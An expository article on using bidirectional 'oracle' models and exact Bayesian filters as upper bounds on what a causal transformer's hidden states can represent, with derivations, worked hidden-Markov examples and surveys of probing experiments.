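# Bidirectional oracle models as estimates of what a causal transformer could represent

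## Causal models, bidirectional models and the question an oracle answers

Most language models that generate text are causal transformers, neural networks whose computation at each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. ("Causal" here refers to the order of the words, not to cause and effect.) Other transformers, which researchers usually call encoders, are bidirectional, so their computation at each word can depend on the whole text, including the words that follow. Researchers who want to know how much a causal model could represent about a text sometimes train or reuse a model that has access to more of the text, called an oracle, and treat the oracle's score as an upper limit.

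The practice has no standard name, and no single paper introduced it. Researchers use it in work on parsing, human reading times, dialogue systems and interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), usually as one step in an argument about something else. How informative the ceiling is depends on what input the oracle receives and which property of the causal model the researcher wants to bound.

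### Tokens, hidden states and the causal mask

Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious" and "ing" as typical pieces. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, which is a list of numbers, and the transformer usually adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

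Attention is the step at which positions exchange information. At each position t the layer computes a query vector q, and at each position s it computes a key vector k and a value vector v. The match between a query and a key gives a score:

score(t, s) = q_t · k_s / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. The layer turns the scores at position t into weights that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. It then mixes the value vectors in those proportions. A bidirectional model does this for every pair of positions. A causal model has one extra rule, the causal mask: wherever s comes after t, minus infinity replaces the score. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get no weight at all.

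Take the four tokens "The old man the", counting each word as one token.

| Position | Token | Positions a causal state can read | Positions a bidirectional state can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | old | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | man | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | the | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

If all the scores were equal, the bidirectional state at "man" would take a quarter of its mixture from each of the four tokens. The causal state would take a third from each of the first three and nothing from the fourth.

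Adding layers does not give a position access to the later tokens that the mask hides. In the second layer, position 3 reads the first-layer states at positions 1 to 3, and none of those contains anything from position 4. The same holds at every layer above. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as an equation in which the model's output at position i given all n tokens equals its output given only the first i tokens, called the prefix. Access to earlier tokens is also limited, because a state can draw only on tokens inside the model's context window (*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026).

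The mask also makes causal states permanent, so no later word changes the state at "man". A bidirectional model has to recompute its states whenever the text grows, and the earlier ones change. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) measured this change in BERT, a widely used encoder, by running it afresh on each longer prefix. They used cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. In ordinary sentences without special ambiguity, the next word shifted a token's final-layer state by 0.34 to 0.39 on average, and the word after that shifted it by about 0.1. So a good deal of what BERT encodes at a word comes from the next word, which cannot affect a causal state at that word.

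### Probes

People cannot read a hidden state directly, so researchers usually train a probe, which is a small model that predicts some property of the text from another model's hidden states. The other model stays frozen during this training.

In *Spying on your neighbors*, for example, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and asked, among other things, whether the object is animate. For each question, they made 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences. They ran a language model over the sentences, kept the vector at one chosen word, and paired it with the right answer. They then trained a small network with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units to predict the answer from the vector, and measured its accuracy on the test sentences. They did this separately for each of the five words.

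In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) reran part of this test on newer models. Here is how often a probe correctly identified the object's animacy from the hidden state at each word, for BERT and for Sheared-Llama, a causal model with 2,048-dimensional hidden states.

| State at | The | lawyer | questioned | the | judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-Llama (causal) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
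| BERT-base (bidirectional) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In the causal row, accuracy is roughly 50% until the object appears, then perfect. The mask hides the object from earlier positions, but accuracy there is also low because of how the dataset was built. Klafka and Ettinger balanced the two answers and accepted some implausible pairings of noun and verb, such as a car betraying a judge, so the first four words give almost no hint about the fifth. In ordinary prose, "The lawyer questioned the" is likely to be followed by a person, and a causal state at the second "the" could represent that expectation.

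As Wu and colleagues point out, a probe may learn to do the task on its own, in which case its score overstates what the model encodes. One common check is to give the probe random labels. When Feng and colleagues did this for the animacy of the subject, accuracy on BERT's states fell to between 0.49 and 0.53, which suggests that memorisation contributed little to the high scores on the real labels.

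### Entropy and mutual information

Accuracy is a rough measure of information, and arguments about ceilings usually need a finer one. The entropy of an unknown Y is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because heads is already the safe guess. Mutual information is the amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

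I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose someone watches a fair coin land and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the call, a listener has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. Afterwards 0.47 bits remain, so the call carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. It would carry the full bit if the caller were never wrong, and none if the caller called heads or tails at random.

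The same reasoning applies when the property replaces the coin and a hidden state replaces the call. Animacy in the sentences above is a balanced yes-or-no label, so it carries 1 bit of information. If a probe predicts it from the state with 94% accuracy, then by Fano's inequality the state holds at least 0.67 of that bit, sampling error aside. A low score does not show that the information is missing, because this kind of probe may be unable to extract it. A measure called V-information makes this distinction precise.

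### "The old man the boat"

In the sentence "The old man the boat", "the old" means old people and "man" is a verb meaning "crew". Most readers first take "the old man" as a phrase about an elderly man, and have to go back when they reach the second "the". Linguists call such sentences garden paths.

In "The old man the boat", a model that processes the whole sentence can label "man" as a verb because "the boat" needs a verb before it. A causal model that has processed only the first three words cannot do so reliably, whatever its size or training. "The old man fell asleep" begins with the same three tokens, so the causal state at "man" is identical in both sentences. Any probe that reads only this state must give the same answer for both and will be wrong for one of them. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves a similar result for a different task. If a decoder's inputs are the same in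 two equally likely situations but the right answers differ, its accuracy cannot exceed one half.

In real text, one reading is usually much more likely than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that ninety-nine of a hundred sentences beginning "The old man" use "man" as a noun. The best guess from those three words is then "noun", which is right 99% of the time and leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty. A model that sees the whole sentence can get all hundred right. The information needed to classify the remaining sentence is in the later words, so no amount of training will put it into a causal model's state at position 3.

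At "man" in "The old man the boat", a causal model's state can encode only how likely the word is to be a noun or a verb. Madureira and colleagues make this point with the word "can", noting that a causal tagger has to output one label immediately, even if its hidden state encodes the ambiguity. The state at "boat" has more context and may well encode that "man" was a verb, which a probe there could recover. It would be a mistake to report that result as something the model had represented at "man".

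### Two kinds of oracle

The example shows two things a researcher might mean by a ceiling. A full-sequence oracle predicts a property at position t from the whole text, including the tokens after t. A prefix-limited oracle is a separate model that gets only the prefix, though it may be bidirectional within it. For "man" after three words, a full-sequence oracle can predict "verb", while a good prefix-limited oracle predicts "noun" with near certainty.

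A model can use bidirectional attention within a prefix without seeing any tokens after it. *ENTP* (2024), short for encoder-only next token prediction, compares encoders and causal transformers that differ only in the attention mask. It shows that an encoder fed one prefix at a time is itself a causal model, in the sense that each output depends only on the tokens so far. The encoder's internal computation still differs from a causal transformer's, because its state at one token can depend on later tokens in the prefix. In the prefix "The old man", for example, the encoder's state at "old" can depend on "man".

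Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, built something close to a prefix-limited oracle to predict where human readers slow down. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a bidirectional encoder, to give a probability to every possible grammatical tree for a sentence. In each training example, they replaced all the words from a random position onwards with a blank marker, so the parser learned to spread probability over the possible continuations. In their example, "The old man the boat", they expect the parser to favour the tree in which "man" is a noun after reading "The old man", then to shift probability towards the verb after the next "the".

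The parser's input has one blank for each missing token, including the full stop, which leaks the length of the sentence from the start. Zhou and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the human readers had seen a row of dashes. It makes the parser slightly too high an upper bound for a causal model, which isn't given the number of missing tokens. For example, if "The old man" must be followed by exactly two words and a full stop, some continuations are ruled out.

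Another method is to take a bidirectional model trained on complete sentences and feed it prefixes without further training. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (2020) did this with models that label each word, to find out whether they could be used in dialogue systems that must respond before a speaker finishes. Madureira and colleagues call the procedure restart-incrementality. The model cannot see later words, but truncated sentences are unlike anything in its training, so a poor score may reflect that mismatch rather than a lack of information in the prefix. Zhou's way of training seems clearly better for estimating a ceiling.

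For a word early in a sentence, a causal model has less context available than a full-sequence oracle, so a lower score there does not by itself show that the causal model is less sensitive to context (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*).

The word "oracle" is also used in this literature for things other than the kind of ceiling described here. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues use it for language models that answer questions in words about another model's hidden states. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also describes a hypothetical "true" oracle against which to judge these models.

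### Four questions about a property

If an oracle predicts some property well, at least four claims about the causal model might seem to follow, and each answers a different question.

- Available: does the prefix settle the property, or at least shift the odds on it, for a reader with unlimited computing power?
- Representable: could the architecture, under some setting of its weights, compute the property from the prefix and store it in a hidden state?
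- Decodable: can a stated kind of probe recover the property from the hidden states of the model that someone actually trained?
- Used: does changing that information inside the model change the model's output?

If information is not available in the prefix, the model cannot represent it, because the model computes its states from the prefix. If the information is available, the model may still fail to compute or use it. A prefix containing two 100-digit numbers determines their product, but a transformer with a dozen layers may have no setting of its weights that computes the product in a single pass. Even when an architecture can compute something, training may not have led the model to do so. A probe may also find information that has no effect on what the model does next.

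*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of that last possibility. It looked only at trials on which a model had picked the wrong answer from about fifty candidates, and trained a linear probe on the final layer to find the right one. In one setting the probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, against a chance rate of about 2%. The information the probe used may still have affected the model's output, but too weakly to change the answer. To find out, researchers have to alter the state and see whether the output changes.

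Sion's rule is that failing to detect information tells us only about the instrument and cases tested, and does not show that the information is absent from the model. For example, a linear probe can miss information that a later layer of the same model uses.

Papers use different terms for these ideas. *What do your logits know?* (2026) says that probing measures "information availability in a representation, not causal use", where "availability" means what the list above calls decodability. The evidence is also uneven across model types and methods. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what transformers encode about syntax. Of these, 59% studied only bidirectional models, 28% studied only causal ones, and 13% compared the two. Only 19% used methods that intervene on the model, which are needed to test whether it uses the information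 it encodes.

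## Information in the prefix and information in the whole sequence

A causal model's state cannot hold more information about a property than the prefix does. The proof of this also gives the exact amount by which a full-sequence oracle overstates this limit.

Let Y be the property of interest, such as the part of speech of "man". X≤t stands for the prefix, X>t for the tokens after position t, and X1:T for a whole text of T tokens. H_t is the hidden state at position t, while H with brackets is still entropy.

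### Deriving the ceiling

Because of the causal mask, a trained model's causal state H_t is a function of the prefix.

The proof also needs conditional mutual information, which is the amount that B adds about Y for someone who already has C:

I(B; Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | B, C)

Learning two things together gives the same total as learning one and then the other. This is the chain rule, and it works in either order. For the prefix and the hidden state, it gives:

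I(X≤t, H_t; Y) = I(X≤t; Y) + I(H_t; Y | X≤t)

I(X≤t, H_t; Y) = I(H_t; Y) + I(X≤t; Y | H_t)

Someone who has the prefix and the model's weights can compute H_t, so the state adds nothing, and I(H_t; Y | X≤t) is zero. Setting the two lines equal leaves:

I(H_t; Y) = I(X≤t; Y) − I(X≤t; Y | H_t)

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so the state contains at most as much information about Y as the prefix does. Computing something from data cannot add information about anything else, a result called the data processing inequality. This holds even if Y is a later token, in which case the state can contain only what can be inferred about that token from the prefix.

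The chain rule also splits the information in the whole text:

I(X1:T; Y) = I(X≤t; Y) + I(X>t; Y | X≤t)

On the right are the available information and the future-only information. Neither can be negative, so:

I(H_t; Y) ≤ I(X≤t; Y) ≤ I(X1:T; Y)

An ideal oracle that reads the full sequence gives a valid upper bound on what a causal state can represent about a property. This bound is looser than the prefix bound by exactly the information about the property that later tokens add to the prefix. If the property depends only on the prefix, such as whether a negation has already occurred, later tokens add nothing and the two bounds are equal.

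Now suppose a researcher finds that a causal state falls short of an ideal full-sequence oracle. Combining the equations shows what the shortfall contains:

I(X1:T; Y) − I(H_t; Y) = I(X≤t; Y | H_t) + I(X>t; Y | X≤t)

The causal model's shortfall from the bidirectional oracle is the sum of I(X≤t; Y | H_t), the information about Y in the prefix that the model discarded, and I(X>t; Y | X≤t), the information about Y that only later tokens add. Only the first term is attributable to the model, and the shortfall alone doesn't determine its size. Estimating it also requires an estimate of the prefix ceiling, I(X≤t; Y).

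Testing how well the later tokens predict Y on their own can badly mismeasure the future-only part, because two unrelated variables can become dependent once a third is known, as Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) point out in *Taxonomy of Prediction*. For example, if Y is whether two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it. With the first toss as the prefix, the future-only information is one bit, but a test on the second toss alone would measure zero.

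The inequalities describe ideal readers who know the general statistics of text. They ignore limits on computation, which can only lower what a real model achieves. They also assume that the test texts are new. A model that memorised a passage in training may recognise it from its first words and so exceed a ceiling estimated from unfamiliar text.

### A worked example with two topics

Suppose a text is always on one of two topics, A or B, and each word suggests one of them. The text is equally likely to start on either topic. The topic stays the same from one word to the next with probability 0.9, and each word suggests the current topic with probability 0.8. A reader sees the words but never the topics. This is a hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state depends only on the previous state and produces a visible output.

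Before reading anything, the reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the topic at word 1. Word 1 indicates the correct topic 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of an 80/20 split. Word 1 therefore carries 0.28 bits about the topic, and a causal state at word 1 can hold no more than that.

Word 2 is also evidence about the topic at word 1, though weaker. It matches that topic if the topic stayed and the word is right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or if the topic switched and the word is wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). So it matches with probability 0.74.

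Both words indicate the first topic correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.592, and both indicate the same wrong topic with probability 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052. They therefore indicate the same topic 64.4% of the time, and when they do, word 1 is correct with probability 0.592 / 0.644, or about 92%. The same arithmetic applies when they indicate different topics.

| Words 1 and 2 | How often | Chance that word 1 is right | Uncertainty left |
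|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 64.4% | 91.9% | 0.405 bits |
| Disagree | 35.6% | 58.4% | 0.979 bits |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.644 × 0.405 + 0.356 × 0.979 = 0.61 bits, so the two words together carry 0.39 bits about the first topic. Of these, 0.28 bits are available at word 1, and the other 0.11 are available only after word 2.

Seeing the second word does not change the reader's accuracy, which stays at 80% because the best guess is always the topic that word 1 indicates, whether or not the words agree. The second word changes only how confident the reader should be. Comparing an ideal prefix-limited oracle with an ideal full-sequence oracle by accuracy would therefore show no gap, even though the full-sequence oracle has 40% more information.

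Accuracy improves only when later evidence is strong enough to change the guess, which can happen with a third word. If word 1 indicates A but words 2 and 3 both indicate B, the chance that the first topic was A falls to 44%, and the reader should guess B instead.

| What the reader has | Information about the topic at word 1 | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.28 bits | 80% |
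| Words 1 and 2 | 0.39 bits | 80% |
| Words 1 to 3 | 0.43 bits | 82.3% |
| Word 1, and the topic at word 2 | 0.64 bits | 90% |

The last row is an upper limit for texts of any length. Later words give information about the first topic only through the topic at word 2, so they can never add more information than knowing that topic would.

A researcher can avoid the problem by also reporting log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability the oracle assigned to the right answer. For an ideal reader, log loss equals the remaining uncertainty, so here it falls from 0.72 to 0.61 bits while accuracy stays the same.

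### Filtering and smoothing

In statistics, filtering means estimating a hidden state from the observations so far, and smoothing means estimating it from the whole sequence. An ideal bidirectional model can smooth, but an ideal causal model can only filter, because it has no access to later tokens.

A filter keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. At each new observation it does three things:

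1. It adjusts the belief for the chance that the state has changed.
2. It multiplies each state's probability by the chance that this state would produce the observation.
3. It rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Smoothing adds a backward pass that computes, for each possible state at position t, the probability of everything that comes later. Multiplying this by the filter's belief and rescaling gives the smoothed belief.

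In a text whose first word indicates A and whose second indicates B, the filter assigns probability 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B at word 1. The second word has probability 0.26 if the first topic was A and 0.74 if it was B. Multiplying the two probabilities for each topic gives 0.208 for A and 0.148 for B, which rescale to 0.584 and 0.416. The 0.584 is the 58.4% in the table for words that disagree.

A trained transformer can come very close to the exact filter. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compared the entropy of a 2.68-million-parameter transformer's predictions with that of the exact filter on hidden Markov sequences. The difference averaged 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ bits over the 20 steps used in training. So transformers seem able to get close to the prefix ceiling on small problems like this one.

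The filter must also stop at the right token. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) distinguishes the belief about a state before its own token arrives from the belief afterwards. In the topic example, the reader has 0.17 bits of information about the topic at word 2 before seeing that word and 0.39 bits after, so an error of one position would more than double the ceiling or cut it by more than half. The prefix as defined here includes the token at t, so the filter should use the belief after that token. Abdullah X uses the belief before it, because in that paper's numbering the model at position t has only the earlier tokens.

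### A separate ceiling at every position

The bound on H_t applies only to the state at position t. The next state draws on a longer prefix, so its bound is higher, even for the same fact. In the topic example, the causal state at word 1 can hold at most 0.28 bits about the first topic, while the state at word 2 can hold up to 0.39. *AI in a vat* (2025) calls a belief about an earlier state retrodictive when it is revised using later observations, and compares it to the backward pass of smoothing.

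So a claim about what the model represents at "man" needs an oracle limited to the prefix, unlike a claim about what it represents by the end of the sentence, which needs a full-sequence oracle. A non-causal probe can exceed the prefix ceiling for position t without contradicting any theorem, because it reads states after t, which are computed from longer prefixes.

At the last position the prefix is the whole text, so the future-only information is zero. In a two-word text, a causal model and a bidirectional model can each have 0.39 bits about the topic at word 2. The same is true when a probe reads the final state to predict a property of the whole text, such as whether a review is favourable, because there are no later tokens for the bidirectional model to use.

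Averaging the gap over positions hides how it differs between them. In the two-word example, the gap is 0.11 bits at word 1 and zero at word 2, so the average of 0.06 matches neither position. It seems better to report the gap separately for each position, or at least to group it by the number of tokens still to come.

### Oracular information

Computational mechanics, a field that studies how processes store and transmit information, has had a name for future-only information since 2010. In *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010), Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues consider models that generate a sequence by moving between hidden states. They define the oracular information of such a model as

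ζ = I(R; future | past)

where R is the model's current state. This is the future-only information about R, for a reader who has an unlimited past and an unlimited future. The word "oracular" refers here to a kind of information and not to a trained model.

They divide the entropy of the state into four parts:

| Part of the state's entropy | Past alone reveals it | Future alone reveals it |
|---|---|---|
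| Excess entropy | Yes | Yes |
| Crypticity | Yes | No |
| Oracular information | No | Yes |
| Gauge information | No | No |

The prefix provides the excess entropy and the crypticity, and the whole sequence adds the oracular information. The gauge information is the uncertainty that remains even after reading the whole sequence. In the topic example, at least 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the first topic similarly remain however long the text is, so a full-sequence oracle that identifies that topic with 90% accuracy would already be as accurate as possible.

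The amount of oracular information depends on how one describes the states. Crutchfield and colleagues show that it is always zero for one description, the ε-machine, which puts two pasts in the same state whenever they lead to the same predictions. The past then determines the state, so the future adds no information about it.

The topics are different, because a topic can switch without any visible sign and the same words can fit either one. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) describes a mouse choosing an escape path and a fox trying to predict it. The mouse's path can depend on internal states that the fox cannot work out from the path so far.

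A full-sequence oracle gives a tight bound if Y summarizes what the past implies about the future, because a long enough prefix then determines Y. The bound may be quite loose if Y is a label that an annotator assigned after reading the whole sentence, as linguists do with parts of speech.

Even for an ε-machine, later symbols can add information when the prefix is short. One example is the Even Process, in which runs of 1s always have even length. Someone who starts reading midway and sees 1, 1, 1 cannot tell whether the latest 1 is the first or second of a pair. Once the next 0 appears, the reader can tell for that 1 and every 1 before it. In Crutchfield and colleagues' version of the process, the first 0 arrives after 10/3 symbols on average.

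A causal state at that 0 can represent how all the earlier 1s pair up, but the causal states at those 1s cannot. After that 0, an ideal causal reader always knows how the 1s pair up, so a full-sequence oracle has no further advantage. In natural text, the oracle's advantage may also lie mostly near the beginning, although a garden-path sentence can bring it back at any point.

### Experiments in which the prefix ceiling is exact

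No one can compute exactly what a prefix of ordinary English implies about a hidden property, but when a sequence comes from a known hidden Markov model, running the filter on a prefix gives the exact probability of each hidden state. Several groups have trained causal transformers on such sequences and looked for these probabilities in the trained models.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, began with Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. They trained a transformer to predict the next token. For every possible input, they also computed the exact belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given that input. The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 the points form a fractal. The researchers then fitted a linear map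 from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal.

Further checks indicated that the pattern was not an artifact of fitting the map. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs still worked on the other 80%. A map fitted after shuffling the beliefs among the inputs sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The error also fell as training went on.

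A second process emits two random bits and then a third that records whether they differ. Two prefixes can lead to the same next-token prediction but different predictions further ahead, so the experiment could test whether the model encoded more than the next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the model's representations of different beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the measured distances, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%.

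No single layer linearly represented the full set of beliefs, but all the layers at a position together did. The data processing inequality applies to all of a position's layers jointly, so a probe on one layer can score well below the upper bound even if the model discarded nothing.

These experiments are informative because their target, the belief, is a function of the prefix. A perfect causal model could therefore encode it exactly, and a probe could score 100%. The prefix does not fully determine the hidden state itself, so in the topic example, a probe for the topic at word 1 could never exceed 80% accuracy. A reader who didn't know about this ceiling might blame the model for the remaining errors.

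In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked how a transformer computes the belief. A filter processes tokens one at a time, while attention combines them all at once. In one-layer models trained on Mess3, the exact beliefs appeared only at the end of the layer. Straight after attention, the states formed a different fractal, which matched a simpler rule that starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token, giving older tokens less weight.

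In the topic example, this rule can produce a value that isn't a probability. After two words that both indicate A, it starts at 0.5, adds 0.3 for the recent word and 0.24 for the older one, and gives 1.04. The exact belief that the current topic is A is 0.92. In the transformer, the rest of the layer, which processes each position separately, converts the sums to the correct values. The exact belief is therefore the right standard for the finished state, but not necessarily for every intermediate step.

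A model can score high on such tests without having learned to track beliefs. Abdullah X trained two-layer transformers on four-state processes with three levels of noise. Linear probes accounted for 78% to 93% of the variation in the exact beliefs. He also ran the same kind of probe on an untrained transformer with random weights and on a record of the last four tokens. The table gives the average mismatch with the exact belief (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), where lower is better.

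| Noise | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| High | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

A model with random weights still mixes recent tokens into its hidden state, and in these processes recent tokens are nearly enough to compute the belief. Consistent with this, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that a transformer that had learned one hidden Markov model almost exactly matched the best predictor based on the last eight observations. So a probe score near the ceiling shows that the information is in the state, but we need an untrained control before we can credit training for it.

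### From toy sequences towards ordinary text

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states. Natural language would need far more, and Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief would not fit into a transformer's hidden state without compression. A model could compress the belief by tracking separate parts of the world separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers on five independent processes at once. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 10. The trained models used about 10. Early in training, they tended to represent the beliefs separately even when the processes were not quite independent, so their hidden states lost some of the predictive information available in the prefix.

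Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, computed an exact ceiling for text closer to prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its hidden states in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring, at each token. The active direction stayed the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95, and otherwise moved to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea could build an exact filter because the nudges were controlled and their effect on every token's probability could be computed. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

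The exact filter identified the active direction 76.2% of the time. The best probe on the new transformer was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight directions. A full-sequence oracle would probably have scored above 76.2%, but some of the gap between it and the probe would have come from information found only later in the sequence. The exact filter uses only the prefix, so none of the gap between it and the probe comes from future information. That gap reflects a mixture of what the transformer never learned, what it discarded and what a linear probe could not extract.

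A comparison model was trained on the same eight directions, but they could jump to any other direction instead of only to neighbours. A probe on it reached 52% on the same test documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the directions, and only a little from learning how one follows another.

When text has no planted variable, there is no exact belief to check against. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a model's states on naturalistic text for the shapes that beliefs should form. It found one candidate supported by both prediction and intervention, and describes the findings as preliminary.

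### Exact ceilings for bidirectional models

The corresponding benchmark for a bidirectional model is the smoothed belief. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) computes one for masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks and can use the tokens on both sides of each blank. Because the sequences come from a known Markov chain, forward and backward passes that treat the blanks as missing observations give the exact probability of every possible token in each blank. The paper calls these probabilities the oracle posterior.

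*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) uses one encoder to summarise the prefix and another to summarise the suffix, and trains them together to predict the token after the prefix and the token before the suffix. This design would suit a direct measurement of the information that only future tokens provide. A probe on the prefix summary alone is subject to the filtering ceiling, which is set by the information in the prefix. If the suffix begins right after the prefix, a probe on both summaries is subject only to the smoothing ceiling, which is set by the information in the whole sequence.

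A bidirectional version of the Mess3 experiment would fit a linear map from an encoder's state at each position to the smoothed belief there. If a text's two words indicate topic A and then topic B, the target at word 1 would be a 58% chance of topic A, compared with 80% for a causal model.

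## What a trained oracle measures

The ceilings in the previous section apply to ideal readers. Nobody has an ideal reader of English, so researchers train a network and use its score instead. That score depends on the information in the text, but also on what the network can compute, how well its training went and how many labelled examples it had. A causal model can therefore beat a trained oracle, even one that reads the whole text, without contradicting any theorem.

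### States that keep the whole text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that mutual information is the wrong tool for finding out what a model has learned. By the data processing inequality, a model's states contain no more information about a property than the text does. Suppose also that no two texts ever produce the same states. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work back from the states to the text, so the text cannot contain more information than the states either. The two amounts must be equal, whatever the property:

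I(states; Y) = I(text; Y)

The argument does not account for rounding or for the computation needed to recover the input from the representation. Pimentel and colleagues applied it to BERT and concluded that, if probing means measuring mutual information, there is no point in probing BERT for syntax, because the result is the amount of information about syntax in the sentence itself.

They assumed that different texts give different states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for causal models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, given exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions. Two different prompts can share a last-token state only for a set of weights that random initialization has zero probability of producing, and gradient descent does not move the weights into that set. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token states of 100,000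 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

If a state identifies its prefix, then I(X≤t; Y | H_t) is zero in the previous section's notation. The causal model has then discarded no information from the prefix, and it lacks only what an ideal bidirectional oracle can learn from later tokens alone. This is also true of a transformer with random weights, since the proof covers untrained models. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, or a good model from a bad one.

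Real models round their numbers, which weakens the premise a little. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with states rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that rounding can also give long sequences the same state when they differ only in how many times the last token repeats. The premise still seems reasonable for prompts of ordinary length.

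A prompt can be recovered from a model's hidden states in practice as well as in theory. Nikolaou and colleagues try candidate tokens at the first position, run the model on each, keep the one that reproduces the observed state, and repeat this at each later position. This recovered all 100 of their test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly. But the search, which a linear probe cannot perform, requires the model's weights, the states at every position, and many runs of the model.

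In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion, replying that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". Their example is a table that assigns every sentence a unique whole number. That number has exactly as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's states do, but it is useless for predicting anything. BERT makes properties easier to extract, which mutual information does not measure. Pimentel and colleagues had themselves asked for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

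### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one. They fix a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average log loss that any of them can approach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the right answer after seeing X. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without any input. The V-information is the improvement:

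I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V must also include predictors that ignore their input, so that extra input can never make the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. The arrow is there because V-information can differ between the two directions. For example, if X is a message and Y is its encrypted form, a limited predictor may get a great deal from X about Y and almost nothing from Y about X, because encrypting is easy and decrypting without the key is hard.

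Suppose a text contains an encrypted bit C and a key K, both of which look like fair coin tosses. The secret bit Y is 1 when C and K differ and 0 when they match. Together C and K determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is 1 bit. A linear probe given C and K can put more weight on C, but this helps when K is 0 and hurts just as much when K is 1. The same is true of K, so the probe's best prediction is always 50%. Its loss is 1 bit and the V-information is zero.

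If a layer of the model computes whether C and K differ and stores the result D, the linear probe can read D directly.

| What the probe reads | Mutual information with Y | V-information for linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| C and K | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| C, K and D | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Computation can create usable information, even though the data processing inequality means it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues make the same point with real encryption. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information but makes the message far more useful to any practical reader.

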